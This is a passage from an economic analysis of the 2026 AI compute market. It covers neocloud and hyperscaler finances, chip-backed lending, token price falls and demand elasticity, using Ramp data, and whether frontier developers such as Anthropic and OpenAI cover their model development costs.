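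Fixed contracts are dangerous when a cloud agrees the rent before it buys the hardware. If the invented chip's capital cost rises by 20% in the meantime, to $48,000, its break-even rent rises by 28 cents and the margin on a $2.10 contract disappears. Memory prices have risen so much that this was a real risk for any cloud that took orders in 2025 without locking in its equipment prices.

### CoreWeave and the smaller neoclouds

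CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million.

| CoreWeave | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5% | Over 10% |
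| Interest | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Order backlog at end of quarter | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave's adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares. With that pay included, its third-quarter operating margin was just under 6%. Interest took up about 23% of revenue, almost the same share as a year earlier, so growth has not yet made the debt easier to afford. CoreWeave would need to roughly quadruple its operating margin to cover its interest at its current revenue.

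Depreciation explains most of the gap between what CoreWeave's chips earn and what the company reports. In the second quarter, CoreWeave (2026) reported adjusted earnings of $1.51 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 59% of revenue. After depreciation and amortisation, $128 million remained. If the $1.38 billion difference were all depreciation on servers written off over six years, writing them off over four would have added about $690 million of costs and produced an adjusted operating loss of more than $560 million. The real effect would be smaller, because some of the depreciation is on other assets.

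CoreWeave's defenders can fairly say that these figures come from a company that is still building its sites. It expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects this year, about three times its revenue, and it has to borrow for sites before they bring in any rent. The jump in its margin between the two quarters suggests that new sites help once they open. Its backlog of promised revenue is about ten times this year's expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion, but the value of that backlog depends on the cost of delivering the computing and on whether the customers can pay. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" after the November results.

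Smaller companies show how far signed orders can run ahead of revenue. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes a series of them:

- Nscale has signed contracts worth $103.4 billion, most of which depend on data centres that are not yet running.
- QumulusAI billed $6.7 million in the June quarter and later reported $523.4 million of signed business.
- ChronoScale billed $41.5 million in the three months to August, but providing the service cost it $45.6 million.
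- WhiteFiber had to stop billing for 20 megawatts of capacity in November because of work on electrical switchgear.

ChronoScale lost about 10% on its sales before head-office costs, in a quarter when chips were scarce and chip rents were rising. A shortage evidently doesn't guarantee a profit for every company that owns or leases chips.

Even Nebius, with its strong orders and rising prices, has had to borrow short-term. In October it took a 364-day, $3.5 billion loan from Citi, with an interest margin that rises every 90 days. Such loans are meant to last until the borrower can sell long-term bonds, so Nebius has to refinance within a year, whatever the bond market is like by then.

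### Oracle and the hyperscalers

The largest cloud companies can pay for chips with money from their other businesses. They also borrow more cheaply, which lowers the rent they need to break even. The hypothetical chip breaks even at $1.64 an hour if its owner pays 5% for capital, and at $2.04 if its owner pays 16%. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that yields on some CoreWeave bonds have passed 16%.

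The hyperscalers have plenty of demand. Amazon's cloud has a $578 billion backlog, and Microsoft says it cannot meet all its orders. But spending on data centres is straining their cash. It will reduce their profits later, because depreciation starts only when a data centre opens, which can be years after the company began paying for it.

Morgan Stanley forecast early in 2026 that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet would book more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years. *Mind The GAAP Again* presents this as support for Burry, but Morgan Stanley assumed that chips last up to six years, so its forecast is not evidence that six years is too long. Depreciation rises steeply in the forecast even on the companies' own assumptions, and a shorter chip life would move more of it into earlier years.

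The bank also worked out how much these companies would have to cut their other costs to reach the profits that stock-market analysts expected. Both columns below are approximate.

| Company | Depreciation as a share of expenses in 2029 | Cut needed in other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 42% | $15 billion |
| Meta | 35% | $40 billion |
| Microsoft | 32% | $30 billion |
| Alphabet | 15% | $38 billion |

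Cuts of this size look unlikely while the companies are expanding. Meta, which mostly uses its chips itself, said at the time that its total expenses could rise by as much as 44% in 2026. More plausibly, revenue will beat the forecasts or profit margins will shrink. These estimates came before most of the rise in chip rents, which helps companies that sell computing more than it helps Meta.

Oracle, a database company that has borrowed to build a large AI cloud, is the most exposed of the four. Its depreciation could grow from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion in 2029, or 28% of expected revenue. *AI版次贷危机的味道？* (卜, 2026) reports another Morgan Stanley estimate that Oracle's capital spending will equal 76% of its sales in the 2026 financial year and 115% in 2027. Including finance leases, which work much like loans, raises those figures to 101% and 189%. The equivalent figures for Microsoft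 are 44% and 64%. Oracle has also been taking far longer to pay its suppliers, who are in effect lending it money.

Borrowing has risen at the hyperscalers too. Their gross leverage, which compares debt with yearly earnings, doubled from 0.9 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 by June 2026, higher than the average for energy companies. Morgan Stanley also counted about $1.8 trillion of commitments that don't yet appear as debts on balance sheets:

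- about $982 billion of purchase commitments, including Nvidia's own
- about $822 billion of leases that have not yet begun.

Leverage of 1.8 is still modest for companies this profitable. The commitments are more worrying, because the companies cannot easily cancel them if demand slows. A cloud company that owns its chips outright owes no rent on them if they sit idle.

### Nvidia's margin and in-house chips

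Much of K is profit for Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia receives $30,000 of the invented chip's $40,000 capital cost and spends $9,000 making the product. Its gross margin is then $21,000, or 70%. That margin accounts for $5,540 of the yearly capital payment, or about 74 cents of the $1.82 break-even rent. Nvidia receives this money when it sells the chip, whatever happens in the rental market afterwards.

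Google and Amazon can avoid part of it by designing their own chips. In the same example, an in-house chip might cost $9,000 to make, plus $6,000 for design work and an outside partner's fee. That lowers K to $25,000 and the break-even rent to $1.29, about 71% of the Nvidia chip's $1.82. The in-house chip therefore saves money if it does at least 71% as much work as the Nvidia chip.

Several things limit the saving. In-house chips compete for the same scarce memory and TSMC capacity, so higher component prices raise their cost too. Designing a chip is also a fixed expense. A $2 billion design adds $20,000 to each chip in a run of 100,000, which would eliminate the advantage in this example, but only $2,000 in a run of one million. Only companies that install chips on Amazon's scale, more than two million a year, can spread the expense over that many chips. Outside customers with software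 written for Nvidia chips may also refuse to switch or expect a lower rent.

Google's chips have begun to reach customers beyond its own cloud. In June the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged a $35 billion private loan for Anthropic to buy Google chips supplied by Broadcom. Broadcom backed the company set up for the deal, and Google owns 14% of Anthropic. Morgan Stanley, which also arranged the loan, lent money to investors who took part in it.

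Nvidia has responded to its customers' money troubles more with financing than with lower prices. It has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support cloud customers, according to CFi.CN. In August it announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms for schemes intended to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). CoreWeave expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to cover most of its capital needs in 2027.

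A guarantee from Nvidia lowers a neocloud's cost of capital (r) instead of the chip's price (K). If it cuts r from 15% to 10%, the invented chip's break-even rent falls from $2.01 to $1.82, the same saving as a 12% discount on the chip. Nvidia keeps its list price but has to pay if the customer can't. Claims on its guarantees and falling sales are both most likely when chip rents are low, so Nvidia could face them at the same time.

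### Borrowing against chips

In a typical chip-backed loan, a cloud provider sets up a separate company that owns the chips and holds the customer's contract. The lender pays for most of the hardware, and the customer's payments go to the lender first. Some lenders release the money only as each hall of a data centre starts running. If the customer stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and rent them to somebody else.

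A customer contract is usually better security for a loan than the chips. CoreWeave planned a new loan in November that was tied to a set of customer contracts. The interest rate discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds, which are claims on the company as a whole. CoreWeave said it would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Borrowing at 16% instead of 7.25% would add 32 cents an hour to the cost of the invented chip.

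McNulty describes what happens when a lender has to rely on the chips. In June 2025 Elon Musk's xAI borrowed $5 billion under an agreement that lets the lenders take over its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster and rent it out until they have their money back. The lenders would also need engineers who know how to keep the cluster running, because its value depends heavily on its condition. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, so four months' rent would have matched the loan. But that deal was made during a shortage, and borrowers are more likely to default in a glut, when it is harder to find another tenant.

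Chips can also lose value faster than their owner repays the loan. Suppose the owner repays a five-year loan at 10% interest in equal instalments, while the $40,000 chip's resale value falls by 34% a year, the rate at which the composite H100 rent fell from late 2023 to October 2025.

| End of year | Chip's resale value | Still owed on an 80% loan | Still owed on a 50% loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26,400 | $26,800 | $16,700 |
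| 2 | $17,400 | $21,000 | $13,100 |
| 3 | $11,500 | $14,700 | $9,200 |
| 4 | $7,600 | $7,700 | $4,800 |

A lender that advances 80% of the chips' price is owed more than the chips are worth for four years, while one that advances 50% is covered throughout. Lenders who expect rents to fall therefore have good reason to lend a smaller share. Feeley argues that when neoclouds fail, most of the recoverable value will be in their powered sites and grid connections, not their chips. That is plausible for a site with spare power, but the H200's rent of more than $6 in November suggests that lenders could still have recovered a good deal from older chips.

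The Federal Reserve's interest-rate rise in the autumn drew new attention to chip-backed loans, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September. An extra percentage point of interest on all of it would cost about $117 million a quarter, more than half of the company's third-quarter operating profit. The immediate effect would be smaller because part of the debt has a fixed rate, but CoreWeave would pay the higher rate whenever it refinanced.

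In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. SpaceX competes with those companies and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips. CoreWeave's record suggests that lenders have become choosier but are still lending. In the third quarter it raised $4.2 billion from notes that can convert into shares and took out a $2.6 billion loan, and it expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers over the following three months.

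Neoclouds that cannot borrow on their own credit increasingly rely on a larger company's. Google guarantees leases for Fluidstack, which helps Fluidstack's landlords borrow. TensorWave's $6.5 billion lease in Texas relies on the credit of AMD, whose chips it uses, but the building still had no construction funding in October. These arrangements let chips reach the market sooner and leave a few large technology companies responsible for the debts of many smaller ones.

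Investors in the wider bond market kept funding AI in the first half of the year. Companies had issued $236 billion of AI-related bonds by the end of May, and Morgan Stanley expected the total for 2026 to exceed $570 billion, Cleveland Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reports. They issued more than $74 billion in April alone, according to 卜. Project finance for data centres made up 40% of the investment-grade bonds in that total and 85% of the high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue.

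Scarce credit can raise chip rents because it limits how many chips a cloud company can buy. Suppose lenders charge 9% interest, shareholders expect a 20% return, and lenders cut their loans from 80% of a chip's price to 50%. The average cost of capital rises from 11.2% to 14.5%, but the invented chip's break-even rent rises only from $1.86 to $1.99. The number of chips a neocloud can buy changes much more. With $1 billion of its own money, it could buy 125,000 chips at $40,000 each under the old terms but only 50,000 under the new ones.

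If tighter credit left the whole market with 5% fewer chips, and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, rents would be 11% higher. This would benefit clouds that already owned their chips, but not those that still had to borrow. The effect on rents could be small while chips are in short supply, because hyperscalers would probably buy most of the chips that neoclouds could no longer afford. Tighter credit would then change who owns the chips more than it changes the total number. It could reduce the total in 2028 and after, when TSMC's new factories are open and a lack of money may limit purchases more than a lack of chips.

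## When tokens get cheaper, do their sellers earn more or less?

Between July and November 2026, American businesses on the spending platform Ramp used many more tokens, but their monthly token spending rose only about 4% because prices fell almost as fast as use grew. A seller's earnings in such a market depend on how much of any fall in its costs it has to pass on to customers, and how many more tokens they buy at the lower price.

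### How much of a saving reaches customers

Pass-through is the share of a cost change that ends up in the price. When several companies sell the same product and the cost of producing it falls by 10 cents for all of them, each can win customers by undercutting the rest, so the price soon drops by the full 10 cents. Hosts of open-weight models come close to this. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 90 companies serving models in late 2025, up from 27 early that year, and more than 20 of them sold access to some of the same models. If only one host cuts its costs, it can charge just under its rivals' price and keep the rest of the saving until they catch up.

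A seller with no rivals earns more when its tokens become cheaper to serve. If customers buy a − bP tokens at price P, and each token costs c to serve, the seller's profit is (P − c)(a − bP). Profit is highest when P = (a/b + c) ÷ 2, so if the cost per token falls by 10 cents, the seller lowers the price by 5 cents and earns 5 cents more on each token.

Frontier AI developers are somewhere in between. The Cournot model, the textbook model for a market with a few sellers, assumes that each seller decides how much to sell. If demand is a straight line, as above, and there are n equal sellers, customers get n/(n + 1) of a saving that all the sellers make, but only 1/(n + 1) of a saving that one seller makes alone.

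| Equal sellers | Price cut if all save 10 cents | Price cut if only one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 2 | 6.7 cents | 3.3 cents |
| 3 | 7.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 5 | 8.3 cents | 1.7 cents |

Du measured the market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal sellers to about five. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but it would count as highly concentrated under the 1,800 threshold that American competition authorities adopted in 2023.

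Even a monopolist may pass on its whole saving or more, depending on how demand responds to price. With a constant price elasticity of 2, the most profitable price is always twice the serving cost. If the cost falls from 50 cents to 30 cents, the price falls from $1.00 to 60 cents, which is a drop of twice the saving. The seller's profit still rises by two-thirds because it sells 2.8 times as many tokens.

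### When a price cut raises revenue

Revenue is price times quantity, so a price cut raises it only if the quantity grows by a larger factor than the price falls. With a constant elasticity:

*New revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)*

If elasticity is above one, the exponent is negative and a lower price brings in more money. Below one, it brings in less.

Ramp's effective token price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. To spend as much as before, customers would have to buy 69% more tokens (1.15 ÷ 0.68 = 1.69). The next table shows what the same price fall would do at different elasticities. The gross profit figures are based on an initial serving cost of 50 cents per million tokens.

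| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue | Gross profit if serving cost stays at 50 cents | Gross profit if serving cost also falls 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +30% | –23% | –64% | –23% |
| 1 | +69% | No change | –53% | No change |
| 1.5 | +120% | +30% | –39% | +30% |
| 2 | +186% | +69% | –21% | +69% |

If the serving cost doesn't fall, the margin on each million tokens shrinks from 65 cents to 18 cents, and the seller has to sell 3.6 times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. Even at an elasticity of 2, sales grow by less than that, so the seller can report record revenue after the price cut while its gross profit falls.

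People who expect cheaper tokens to raise spending often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. In AI, the equivalent of coal is chip-hours. If better software doubles the tokens from each chip-hour and the token price halves, customers need more chip-hours only when they buy more than twice as many tokens, which again requires an elasticity above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would buy 41% more tokens and need 29% fewer chip-hours.

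During a chip shortage, developers cannot freely add chips, but better software lets them produce more tokens to sell with the chips they have. If a fully used fleet doubles its output, the price has to fall until customers buy all of it. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, the price falls by 29% and revenue per chip rises by 41%, but if it is 0.5, the price falls by 75% and revenue per chip halves. In the second case, every developer would be better off if nobody had found the improvement, but each still has to adopt it because its rivals will.

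### What businesses paid in 2026

Ramp's sample covers businesses that use its corporate cards or bill-payment service, which numbered more than 70,000 in the summer, according to TechInformed. Its measure of AI spending includes subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, tokens bought directly, and rented chips. Start-ups and technology companies are overrepresented in the sample. Ramp also tracks daily token use by a smaller, even more technical group of customers.

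Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (September 2026) reported the 41% price fall and the drop in frontier models' share of tokens from 53% to 45%. It also reported that the 1% of firms that spend the most per employee on AI account for about 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their median monthly spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205.

That last figure now looks unreliable. Ramp first put July's spending by the top 1% at about $7,400 per employee, then raised the estimate to $7,976 and, by November, to $9,873. Those revisions are much larger than the August fall. On the later figures, spending fell 13% from July to August, recovered most of that loss in September and reached a record of about $10,200 in October. It then fell in November for the top 1%, the top 10% and the median firm, in a month that included the Thanksgiving holiday.

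Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that effective prices at the two leading developers had fallen since August 1, by 38% to 48 cents at OpenAI and by 22% to 90 cents at Anthropic. Those falls imply starting prices of about 77 cents and $1.15. Anthropic's tokens therefore went from costing about 50% more than OpenAI's to costing almost twice as much.

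Customers moving to cheaper models can account for part of such a fall. Suppose a customer buys half its tokens at $2 per million and half at 40 cents, an average of $1.20. If it then buys only a quarter at $2 and the rest at 40 cents, the average drops by a third, to 80 cents, even though neither price has changed. Ornn's token indexes, described in The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, can fall in the same way because they divide total dollars paid by total tokens bought.

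Ramp's figures suggest such switching played a small part in late summer. In September, frontier models took about 68% of spending with 45% of tokens, so a frontier token cost roughly 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average. At that ratio, a drop in frontier models' share of tokens from 53% to 45% would lower the average price by only about 7%. Most of the fall in the average price since the start of August must have come from price cuts, more use of cached text, or switching within each group of models.

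Other sources date the fall differently. YipitData, which tracks about 150 trillion tokens a month and covers many much larger customers, found that effective prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May. In a guide for businesses, Ramp gives an average of 72 cents for April, which is hard to reconcile with a peak of $1.15 in March and prices of 77 cents or more at both leading developers in August. It is therefore clearer that prices have fallen since the summer than how far they have fallen since March. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) shows Silicon Data's index dropping as well as Ramp's.

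The decline continued into the autumn. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reported a further 21% fall in a month in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), published on November 11. Total token spending grew by 1.65% in October but by only 0.6% in November, when spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% and spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%, according to his *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026).

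### Anthropic's $600 million

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, the company estimated that price cuts had reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) takes that estimate from the financial site ZeroHedge's reading of the filing.

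Without the cuts, the same tokens would have brought in about $17.56 billion, so the cuts lowered prices by 3.4% on average. At constant prices, the amount sold rose by 52%. Dividing 52% by 3.4% gives an elasticity of about 15, which is implausibly high because it treats all of the growth as a response to the small change in price. Anthropic's sales also grew because it had better models, more customers and more chips to serve them with.

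The $600 million figure has the opposite flaw. It is the discount multiplied by the number of tokens Anthropic sold, so it assumes customers would have bought all of them at the old price. Judging whether the cuts paid off requires knowing how many tokens customers bought only because prices fell. If that was more than 3.4% of the quarter's tokens, the cuts raised Anthropic's revenue, although serving the extra tokens also cost money.

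Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it added $5.40 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.84 billion in the second. SaaStr argues that price cuts explain more of this than summer holidays do, since even the Christmas slowdown reduces a quarter's revenue by only about 3%. By Anthropic's estimate, the cuts account for about $600 million of the $1.44 billion drop. That leaves more than half for other causes, such as heavy users adding less new work.

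Ramp's figures look more promising, because they record prices and spending for the same kind of customer. If the price fell by 21% in a month when spending grew by 1.65%, customers bought about 29% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of 1.07. But businesses were adopting AI throughout the year for reasons unrelated to price. If token use would have grown by 10% that month at unchanged prices, the elasticity is only 0.67. A nearly flat bill could therefore reflect an elasticity of one in a market with no other growth, or a lower elasticity in a growing market, which fits 2026 better.

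### Measured elasticities

The best published estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and the OpenRouter marketplace. Simply comparing prices with use can mislead, because each affects the other. A popular model can keep its price high, for instance, which makes it look as if customers don't mind paying more. To limit this problem, the team compared hosts of the same model and measured how each host's token sales changed when its price changed from one day to the next. They found an elasticity just above one.

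That number describes one host's sales of one model. When a host cuts its price, some of its extra sales come from other hosts and add nothing to the market's total. The elasticity for all tokens should therefore be lower, probably below one, and the team concludes that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

Developers keep cutting prices even when it hurts them collectively, because a price cut can raise one seller's revenue while lowering the whole market's. In a hypothetical market with an elasticity of 0.5, two developers each sell 100 million tokens at $1 per million. If one cuts its price by 20% and takes 40 million tokens of business from the other, its revenue rises from $100 to at least $112. The other then has to match the cut. Once both charge 80 cents and have their old shares back, each sells about 112 million tokens and earns only $89.

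It also helps explain a puzzling claim by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许超, 2026) reports his view that the demand curve for computing is flat and highly sensitive to price, which he regards as bad news for data centres. If demand were that sensitive, the large price cuts of 2026 should have raised total spending sharply, but they did not. Slok has probably noticed customers' readiness to switch between sellers rather than an appetite for far more tokens.

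The estimate is based on daily price changes, so it doesn't measure how customers will respond after a year of low prices, when they have had time to build new products around cheap tokens. The long-run elasticity could be well above one. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching a leading model of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025, while the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Customers had used the savings to buy better models, and they also bought far more tokens. Lower prices explain only some of that growth, because better models and growing familiarity with AI also contributed.

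Evidence about new uses in 2026 is mixed. In October, customer-support departments accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. A Jevons effect requires this kind of new demand. But engineering teams still accounted for 72%, and their spending had fallen since the summer even though their use had risen. Support chatbots also tend to run on cheaper models.

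Agents that work around the clock would be a larger source of demand, because their use would not depend on how many hours people work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for such agents in how token use varies over the week. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. At least among Ramp's customers, people apparently still start and supervise most of the work. Growth in these customers' AI spending also slows with experience, from about 24% a month in a typical firm's first year to 7% a month by its eighteenth month.

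### The price cuts of 2026

Developers seldom cut the list price of an existing model, but at the end of July OpenAI lowered the prices of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, the latter by 80%. The cuts came within three days of the Chinese developer Moonshot releasing Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in September that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

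After an 80% price cut, a seller must sell five times as many tokens to keep revenue level. OpenAI's serving costs can hardly have fallen that far so soon after Luna's launch, so the company must have given up a wide margin or accepted a very thin one. The timing suggests that competition drove the cut more than lower production costs did.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then all cut or froze prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's August article *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. In the autumn OpenAI roughly halved the cost of GPT-6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The GPT-6 figure is less certain than the Opus figure because it comes from SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written digest of a TechCrunch report.

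Chinese developers have set off price cuts before. According to Du, prices began falling faster in May 2024, the month DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at 14 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same month at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4.

Yet few American businesses have moved to open-weight models. These models received about 1% of AI spending on Ramp in late 2026, not counting companies that host their own. Kharazian compares them to budget airlines, which carry a minority of passengers but limit what the big airlines can charge on the same routes. OpenAI's response to Kimi K3 fits that description. The limit is loose, though. Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models selling for about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, a figure they repeated in a 2026 version of the paper for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Closed models still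 handled more than 70% of the tokens.

Switching models is technically easy, since an OpenRouter customer only has to edit a line of code. Ramp's *2026 summer spending benchmarks* (2026) describes AI as a category "where switching is cheap and loyalty is thin." The best-selling model on OpenRouter typically holds first place for only a few months. But most firms use a single model at any one time, and those that use several still give more than 90% of their work to one. Customers evidently test alternatives and then move nearly all their work at once, so a seller's revenue looks stable until a large customer leaves.

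### Are tokens a commodity?

Kharazian argues that customers increasingly treat tokens as a commodity, like wheat or salt, for which no producer can charge more than the going rate. Companies have told Ramp that they now set cheaper models as the default for all employees. The number of serious competitors is also growing. In October, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, up 2.2 percentage points from September. 许 reports that Goldman Sachs estimated in late September that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December, but that demand for high-margin frontier models was growing only half as fast.

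Kharazian's most direct evidence comes from sales of Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market, which cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. In roughly its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls this an upper limit on what businesses will pay for AI. A month is a reasonable test because *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model on OpenRouter usually levels off within weeks. But the result shows only that few customers would pay double for Fable 5's lead over Sol. A model with a larger lead might sell better at the same price.

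The same data also support the case for pricing power. In October frontier models took 69.5% of token spending on Ramp, slightly more than in September. Expensive models also make up more of firms' spending as they gain experience, rising from 25% at the start to 64% by their twenty-first month. By December Kharazian himself had concluded that price cuts explained the slowdown in spending better than customers switching to cheaper models. Anthropic, the more expensive of the two leaders, took 60.5% of token spending in the week to October 23.

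The investor Nnamdi Iregbulem argues in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that the tenfold price gap between open and closed models proves customers pay for something benchmarks miss. The elasticity estimate also fits this view. When a host raises its price by 1%, it loses only slightly more than 1% of its sales. If tokens were interchangeable, like wheat, it would lose nearly all its customers to hosts of the identical model. Measurement problems may explain part of the difference, since the team could not fully separate the effects of price and popularity.

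A customer may pay more per token because a more reliable model can make each completed task cheaper. PitchBook (2026) compares models by their cost per completed task, assuming that an agent's typical attempt uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At late-2026 list prices, without caching, one attempt costs 24 cents with GPT-6 Sol and 96 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. If tokens were the only cost, Fable would have to succeed four times as often to match Sol's cost per completed task. But suppose checking each attempt adds $10 of an employee's time, and Sol succeeds 80% of the time and Fable 90%. A completed task then costs $12.80 with Sol and $12.18 with Fable.

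With those success rates, Anthropic could charge up to $1.52 an attempt before the customer did better with Sol. If Sol's success rate rose to 88%, that limit would drop to 47 cents, about half of what Fable costs now. The premium depends on how much better a model is than the next-best one, so a developer can lose it without its own product getting worse.

Developers with the best models can probably keep charging more than their rivals, but they have not been able to stop prices from falling. Anthropic's tokens cost 1.9 times as much as OpenAI's in early September by Ramp's measure, and 1.8 times as much in October by Ornn's (83 cents against 45 cents). Anthropic held this premium even as its own prices fell. Part of the premium may reflect what its customers buy, such as more output and less cached text.

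SemiAnalysis thought that the heaviest users, who provide most of the revenue, were very unlikely to cut back in 2026. Record spending by Ramp's top 1% in October supports that so far. But these users may still switch developers. Friar has said she would like OpenAI to charge businesses for completed work instead of tokens. That would make its prices harder to compare with a rival's and let it keep more of the savings when a task takes fewer tokens.

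### When prices fall faster than chips improve

For the owner of a chip, the size of the price fall matters less than how it compares with the growth in tokens per chip-hour. Gemmi, Polese and Melodia (2026), in *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities*, express the comparison as a ratio, k:

*k = factor by which the token price falls each year ÷ factor by which tokens per chip-hour rise*

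If the price of a token falls to a third in a year and each chip produces three times as many tokens, k is 1 and a busy chip earns as much as before. If k is 2, the chip's revenue halves every year.

The researchers applied this to an unusual question, whether a mobile-phone company in Milan should run its network on Nvidia chips. These cost more than specialised equipment but can serve an AI model when phone traffic is low. The table gives the ten-year return on each extra dollar spent on the Nvidia chips, after running costs.

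| k | Yearly fall in revenue per busy chip | Network built for current traffic | Network built for ten years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $6.70 | $8.20 |
| 1.25 | 20% | $2.40 | $2.70 |
| 1.5 | 33% | $1.25 | $1.31 |
| 2 | 50% | $0.56 | $0.51 |

The investment never pays for itself if the chip's revenue halves each year (k = 2). The team calls this a hard threshold, but it is specific to their example. The model assumes that AI use grows 16-fold a year regardless of price. More importantly, the threshold depends on how quickly the chip would pay for itself at constant revenue. If revenue shrinks by a factor of k each year, the total over a life of L years is the starting annual revenue multiplied by (1 − k^−L) ÷ ln k. The owner recovers the investment only if that multiple exceeds the payback time, in years, at constant revenue.

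| Payback time at constant revenue | Highest k the owner can survive over six years |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 3.8 |
| 2 years | 1.6 |
| 4 years | 1.16 |

The smaller Milan network would pay for itself in about two years at constant revenue, which is why its threshold lies between 1.5 and 2. At December 2026 rents, a B200 would earn back its price in nine months, so it could withstand a much steeper decline if its owner can get those rents. An owner with a four-year payback loses money if prices fall even a sixth a year faster than efficiency improves.

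Nobody has a good estimate of k for the industry. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices at a fixed ability fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while efficiency on the same chips rose about threefold, which would put k between 1.7 and 3.3. Gemmi and colleagues also use a study that puts the efficiency gain at almost 13-fold a year. With that figure, k would be between 0.4 and 0.8, and each chip would earn more every year. The range is wide partly because the studies measure ability differently, and because owners can switch their chips to newer, better models and charge for the improvement, as long as other sellers haven't already made it cheap.

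## Do AI developers make money at the compute prices they pay?

Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, not counting the shares it gives its staff, on revenue of about $10 billion. Both companies probably charge customers more than it costs to serve them. The main difference between them seems to be how much revenue each can put toward developing its next models.

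### Does each model repay its own development?

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei have both argued that their models are profitable even when their companies are not. They say each model earns enough to cover its development costs, but by then the company is spending far more on the next one.

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion on its first model in year one. The model goes on sale in year two and earns a gross profit of $2 billion before a better one replaces it. Every later model also earns twice its cost, but each costs five times as much as the one before, until the developer stops raising its budget in year four.

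| Year | Gross profit from the current model | Spending on the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | –$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | –$3 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | –$15 billion |
| 4 | $50 billion | $25 billion | +$25 billion |

If we ignore overheads, the result in any year is:

*Result = last year's development spending × (return − growth)*

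Return is the gross profit a model earns per dollar of its development cost, and growth is the factor by which development spending rises each year. A developer with a return of 2 makes money in any year when its development spending less than doubles, but with a return below 1 it loses money even if that spending never grows.

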